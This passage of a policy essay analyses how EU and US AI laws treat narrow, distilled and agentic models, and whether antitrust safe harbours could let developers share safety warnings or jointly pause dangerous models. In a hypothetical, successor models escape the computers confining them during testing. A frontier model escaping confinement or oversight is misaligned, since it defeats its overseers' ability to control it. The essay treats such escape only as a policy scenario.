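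It makes more sense to use computation to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which duties apply. A model that proved harmless could then be exempt from the strict rules, and the testing threshold could be lowered without imposing those rules on every developer above it. But this would still miss a dangerous model trained with so little computation that nobody thinks to test it. California's legislators recognised this problem in SB 53, which states that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

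### Narrow, cheap and dangerous

The table shows which rules would apply to four systems that are hard to classify. The last column assumes that a small company makes each of the first three.

| System | EU rules for general-purpose models | EU rules for high-risk uses | State frontier laws | Anthropic's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design model | Probably not | Only for a listed use | No | No |
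| Small model trained on a large one's answers | Yes, and the systemic-risk duties if the Commission adds it | Only for a listed use | Probably not | No |
| Narrow tools joined into an agent | No | Only for a listed use | No | No |
| General model inside one product | Yes, for the model's developer | Yes, for a listed use | Yes, for the developer of a frontier model | Yes, for a large developer |

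Suppose a university spin-off trains a model on the genetic sequences of viruses to design harmless ones for gene therapy. Somebody else might use it to design a harmful one. The model does not produce ordinary language, images or video, so it does not fit the Commission's guideline for general-purpose models. Designing viruses is not one of the AI Act's listed high-risk uses, and the Act also exempts models made solely for scientific research. The model's lack of general output and its training compute, which was far less than 10²⁶ operations, each exclude it from the state laws. Aguirre's licensing tiers would probably cover it.

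President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report most models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but for models trained mainly on biological sequences the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A separate threshold for a dangerous kind of data is sensible because it doesn't affect translation services or crop-disease programs. However, this one would not have covered the drug-discovery model that generated designs for chemical weapons, because that model worked with small molecules, not biological sequences. A regulator would need a short list of dangerous fields and a capability test for each, applied to both narrow and general models.

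Some of the protection has to come from outside AI law. The second half of Anthropic's framework covers measures that make a biological attack harder to carry out and easier to recover from, wherever the attacker got the capability. These measures would work against someone using the spin-off's model even if no regulator knew the model existed.

### Small models that learn from large ones

Distillation can also keep a capable model below a threshold. Suppose a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one that has 500 billion parameters and took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Producing one token, a word or part of a word, takes about two operations per parameter, or 10¹² for the large model. Generating a training set of 100 billion tokens therefore takes about 10²³ FLOP. If training the small model takes another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the two steps together take about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

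That is roughly half the European line for systemic risk and a twentieth of the American states' line. The state laws also count computation used to modify an earlier model, but the small model is a new one that has only learned from the larger model's answers. Early accounts of the RAISE Act, such as one in the National Law Review, said that it would cover distilled models, but the amendment text that the state senate later published has no such clause. The European Act's recitals count the computation used to generate artificial training data. That adds the 10²³ used to produce the answers but not the 5 × 10²⁶ used to train the larger model, whereas Aguirre would count all of this computation.

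In Europe the small model would still have the basic duties of a general-purpose model, and the Commission could add the systemic-risk duties if the model proved capable enough. The European Act is therefore the best existing law for this case, as long as the Commission notices the model. Examining a finished model does not reliably show whose answers it learned from. The owner of the large model is more likely to notice the copying, and Anthropic wants developers to have a channel for reporting it to the government and to one another.

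Anthropic's proposal handles a leading company's distillation of its own model better than California's law does. It would require a covered developer's risk report to include every model the developer offers to outsiders, regardless of how much computation was used to train it. California only encourages developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

### Narrow tools joined into an agent

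A company could connect four programs that each do a single job and took little computation to train. One reads email, one writes computer code, one makes payments, and a small planning program decides which of the others to use next. Together they could break into a customer's account and empty it before anyone noticed.

The state laws would not apply, because they cover individual frontier models and none of the four programs is one. If the company replaced the planner with a leading language model, that model's developer would already be covered. The laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, but that exception would be hard to apply to a planner that chose every step. The European duties for general-purpose models also apply to individual models, so only the high-risk rules could cover the four programs, and only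 if somebody used them for a listed purpose.

Warner's bill is better suited to this case because its definition includes a "system combining models". Whether it covered this agent would depend on what the agent could do in tests. Aguirre's approach also applies to the whole system, so the agent would lose the safe harbour for narrow systems if the combined programs could do a wide enough range of tasks. Under either approach, somebody has to test the programs after the company has combined them. The makers of the separate programs cannot do this, since they may not know about each other.

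### A general model in one product

An employer might adapt a leading language model to rank job applicants and let its staff use the model for nothing else. Under European law, the model's original developer keeps its duties for the general-purpose model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, that threshold is about 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, far more than an employer would use. If the employer cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. From December 2027 the hiring tool will also have to meet the rules for high-risk systems, which would apply even if it ran on a simple formula.

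In California and New York, a company is a frontier developer only if it has used, or intends to use, that much computation itself. These laws therefore don't cover the employer, but they still cover the model's developer, however narrow the customer's product is. This is reasonable because the employer's restrictions don't constrain a thief who steals the underlying model.

The outcome is less clear if one company trains a very large model and offers it only inside its own hiring product. The state laws apply only to models "designed for generality of output", so the company could argue that it designed this model for hiring. Evidence that the model can also write software or answer questions about chemistry would count against that claim, but an official would first have to get access to the model and test it.

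## Could an antitrust safe harbour cover only the most general systems?

The largest safety risks come mostly from the most capable general models, so Congress could protect cooperation on those models and leave every other AI system under ordinary antitrust law. The safe harbour would cover few models but much of the AI business, because one general model runs many everyday products. Limiting protection by type of system would be useful mainly for agreements to briefly delay a dangerous model. Developers' common tests and their warnings about flaws need other limits.

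### What the combined rule would say

The rule would join an antitrust safe harbour for safety work to the idea of treating general AI separately. It could have three parts:

- Developers may exchange safety information, design common tests and agree on precautions for any model above a set level of generality and capability.
- They must compete as usual over every system below that level.
- They may not agree on prices or customers for any system, whichever side of the line it is on.

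Congress could borrow its definition of the covered systems from state laws on frontier models. The Center for Data Innovation warns that a definition can be so broad that it burdens fairly harmless models, or so narrow that it misses risky ones. In an antitrust safe harbour, too broad a definition would let rivals coordinate on ordinary products, while one that was too narrow would leave them unprotected when they cooperated on a dangerous model.

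The Banks–Schiff bill limits its exemption by danger and purpose instead. The U.S. Senate text sets no threshold for computation or capability, and it takes its definition of AI from a 2019 defence law. Two companies whose narrow programs could design nerve agents could therefore share warnings under the bill, but not under the combined rule. The June amendment published by the House Rules Committee uses the phrase "frontier model risks" in its heading, and the July bill uses it in its long title, but neither defines a frontier model. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a "narrow" exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year, though the Banks–Schiff bill covers a broad range of systems.

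The combined rule is attractive because most AI companies would notice no change. Makers of translation services and crop-disease programs would remain under full antitrust law, and officials would have only a few developers to watch. Felstead insists that the case for safety coordination does not justify a blanket exemption for AI developers, and limiting the safe harbour to the most general systems is one way to avoid granting one.

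Combining the antitrust safe harbour with Aguirre's proposal could also discourage false labels. His safe harbour would spare makers of narrow systems from strict liability, while the antitrust one would protect cooperation on general systems. If both laws used the same definition, a developer that mislabelled a model to gain one protection would lose the other.

### One model behind three products

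Suppose three developers each sell a leading model as a coding tool, a search tool and an assistant, and also sell other companies direct access to it. In testing, all three successor models break out of the computers that confine them, so the developers agree to hold the models back for six months. All the successors are above the line, so the combined rule protects the agreement, but the products that would have used them also stop improving.

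Without the safe harbour, a court might find the delay illegal under the per se rule without defining a market. Under the rule of reason, it would normally need to know where the three companies compete and how much choice their customers have. A common test is whether a single company that controlled every product in a proposed market could profitably raise prices by about 5 per cent. If so many customers would switch to products outside that market that the increase would be unprofitable, the market must be defined more widely.

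Suppose the coding tool sells for $100 a month and costs $40 to run. At $105, the seller earns $65 from each remaining customer instead of $60, so the increase raises profit if fewer than about 7.7 per cent of customers leave. If only 4 per cent of programmers would go back to simpler tools, advanced coding tools are a separate market. But if the search tool has a similar profit margin and 20 per cent of its users would return to ordinary search engines, its market has to include those engines.

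The table gives one possible outcome, with invented figures. A customer's loss is what the improvement would have been worth to them during the six months.

| What the developers sell | Market a court might define | Their combined share | Customers' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tool | Advanced coding tools | 80% | $300 million |
| Assistant | Chatbots, including open models | 60% | $180 million |
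| Access to the model | Leading models sold to other companies | 85% | $60 million |
| Search tool | All internet search | 10% | $24 million |

Programmers lose the most, because they have few alternatives and would benefit most from a better model. Startups that build on the models also have to wait. People who search the web lose little. Rival search engines may gain customers, and the three developers save money on computing.

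A court can define several linked markets in one case. According to Legal 500, a federal judge in the Google advertising technology case found unlawful monopolies in two connected markets, one for the software publishers use to manage advertising space and one for the exchanges that sell it. Felstead notes that the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act* also directs courts to consider effects on "research, development, product, process, and service markets" when they judge joint ventures. Courts may take worldwide capacity into account where appropriate. Counting Chinese open models would reduce the three developers' share, though probably less for customers who cannot use Chinese software.

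The choice of market also affects which benefits count. American courts are generally reluctant to let a gain in one market excuse harm in another. If the delay prevents an attack on a hospital that buys nothing from the developers, that benefit falls outside all four markets. A statute could require courts to count it, but a definition of general AI alone would not.

### Competition below the line

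The instruction to compete as usual on everything below the line is hard to follow when a smaller model is derived from a larger one. During the six months, a developer could train a small coding model on the answers of the successor it is holding back. Some of the dangerous ability may reach the public anyway if the agreement allows the developer to sell the small model, but if the agreement forbids the sale, the developers are restricting competition below the line.

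Sharing safety test results causes a similar problem. A high score for finding weaknesses in software suggests that a model could help hackers, but rivals can also learn from it how good the next coding tool will be. The companies can leave launch dates and prices out of the discussion, but they can't discuss the danger without revealing something about the product.

A joint limit on training computation would also affect suppliers. In 2024 Brookings wrote that AI depends on cloud computing and powerful chips, and that both markets were already concentrated. If the largest buyers agreed to train smaller models, a chip maker could complain that its customers had agreed to buy fewer chips.

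### Matching the limit to the cooperation

Congress could also limit a safe harbour by the type of information companies share, by what they do together, or by how long the protection lasts, and it could set different limits for different purposes. An expert on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's panel doubted that a "one-size" exemption from Congress would be coherent, and the three main kinds of safety cooperation need different treatment.

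| Limit | Warnings about flaws | Common tests | Pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | Poor | Poor | Useful, but not enough |
| Type of information | Best | Useful | Poor |
| Activity | Useful | Best | Poor |
| Duration | Poor | Useful for a trial | Essential, but not enough |

For warnings, the type of information matters most. A string of text that defeats a large model may also defeat a small one, so a rule limited to large models could leave the small model's developer without a warning. A rule based on the type of information would protect the warning regardless of model size. Mondaq cautions that the 2014 statement on cyberthreats, which is limited by type of information, does not necessarily settle whether developers may coordinate on pace, output, capabilities or release dates. That limit suits a warning channel because engineers can share warnings without opening the way to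 a coordinated slowdown.

The permitted information would have to include some facts about customers. According to a summary of the Banks–Schiff bill from the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), Anthropic found that Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models, an average of about 670 per account. An honest customer could easily exceed that average. A rule could let companies compare suspicious accounts while forbidding them to exchange customer lists.

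A limit by activity suits shared tests better than a limit by system. For example, Abbott's Mercatus Center comment asked for guidance on standards and safety testing. A limit by system would be circular, because developers may need the test to find out whether a model is capable enough to qualify. It would also exclude a narrow program for designing viruses, which may need testing as much as a chatbot does. Holland & Knight distinguishes joint safety research from a joint slowdown, and a safe harbour for testing should not cover the slowdown. Limits on the information developers receive would still help. For example, an outside laboratory could tell each developer only its own score.

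An end date suits a trial of a new test better than it suits a permanent warning channel. Engineers could not rely on the channel if its protection lapsed, as the cybersecurity act did.

### A narrow permission to pause

Pacing is the only one of the three for which limiting the safe harbour to certain systems helps much. A list of permitted information cannot restrict pacing, because the companies are promising to hold models back. A law that permitted "delaying models" would authorise the restraint that most worries antitrust lawyers. Restricting the permission to models above a threshold at least keeps the agreement from directly covering ordinary AI products.

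In a 2023 open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, asked developers to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Felstead reports that the letter attracted tens of thousands of signatures but that no developer paused, probably because none could be confident that the others would follow. A safe harbour would let developers promise one another to pause, but they would still have to check compliance. Anthropic has said that the terms of a credible pause must specify what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

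The Banks–Schiff bill leaves much of this to the companies. It sets no maximum length for a delay. Its statement that it does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts applies to exchanges of information and assistance, but not to the separate clause on delays. A court would have to police agreements to delay mainly by asking whether their exclusive purpose was to reduce the listed risk.

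A tighter rule would let companies agree to delay a model only if it was above the line and independent evaluators had found a specified danger in it. The permission could last 90 days and be renewable only if the evaluators still found the danger. Giving an official authority over the delay would add another safeguard. Under this rule, the three developers in the example could hold back models that escape their confinement, but they could not agree to release only one model a year from then on.

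Setting the maximum length is harder. Just Security describes several American companies that have similar models and want to offer them only to trusted partners at first, so that foreign developers cannot copy them. A copier needs access to only one of the models, so the plan fails unless all the companies take part. The article cites a UK AI Security Institute estimate that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025.

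If that gap stayed the same, a one-year delay would keep a useful model from honest customers for months after attackers had an equivalent. But the delay might widen the gap by leaving foreign developers with nothing to copy. Lawmakers could begin with a limit of a few months and extend it if evidence showed that the delay was working.

The government could also stop a dangerous model without any agreement between rivals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which the Department of Commerce could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model. The danger would have to be foreseeable, near and as severe as the catastrophes in the state frontier laws, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. This power would suit the escaping models in the example, but not a general slowdown before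 anyone had found a specific danger.

### Who would be outside

A newcomer just below the line could still compete freely but might miss useful warnings. Suppose the line is 10²⁶ FLOP and a startup trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵. The leaders could discuss a flaw among themselves, but they would risk antitrust liability if they told the startup that its model had the same flaw. According to *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, the threshold in Anthropic's regulatory framework spares small developers but creates a "permissioned frontier". An antitrust line could have a similar effect if only companies above it could join the talks. The Banks–Schiff bill avoids this problem by protecting small developers too.

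But during a joint delay, the startup could catch up with the leaders' existing models and win customers. It would gain most if the delay covered only models proven to be dangerous, so that the startup could keep improving its own.

Makers of open models could join a warning channel, but many could not join a pacing agreement without changing how they work. The scheme by Alaga and Schuett, which Felstead examines, would require developers to stop publishing related research during a pause. A developer whose business depends on publishing would give up more than a developer that sells access to a closed model.

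An American safe harbour would not bind the European Commission, so companies that delayed a model in Europe would still have to satisfy Article 101. It also would not oblige a Chinese developer to slow down. Anthropic's conditions for a meaningful pause include participation by leading developers in several countries, and it has warned that everyone could be less safe if the least cautious developers catch up. That risk is a reason to keep an American delay short, and it weakens the case for any pacing agreement that excludes strong foreign developers.

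### Would developers turn to narrow systems?

If developers could not train larger general models for a while, some of the money might go to specialised tools such as protein predictors and weather programs. That would benefit people who use these tools, and Aguirre wants companies to build more of them. Smaller companies that specialise in them would face stronger competitors, but their customers would have more choice.

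The effect depends on how the law draws the line between general and narrow systems. A line based on training computation encourages developers to build general models that need less of it. Only a line based on breadth or autonomy gives them a direct reason to build narrower systems. Even then, the shift would be beneficial only if the rules for harmful uses of narrow tools remained in force.

The developers might also keep the money they save. If they move into specialised tools, each developer has to choose its fields independently. A safe harbour for general systems should not protect an agreement to divide those fields between them.
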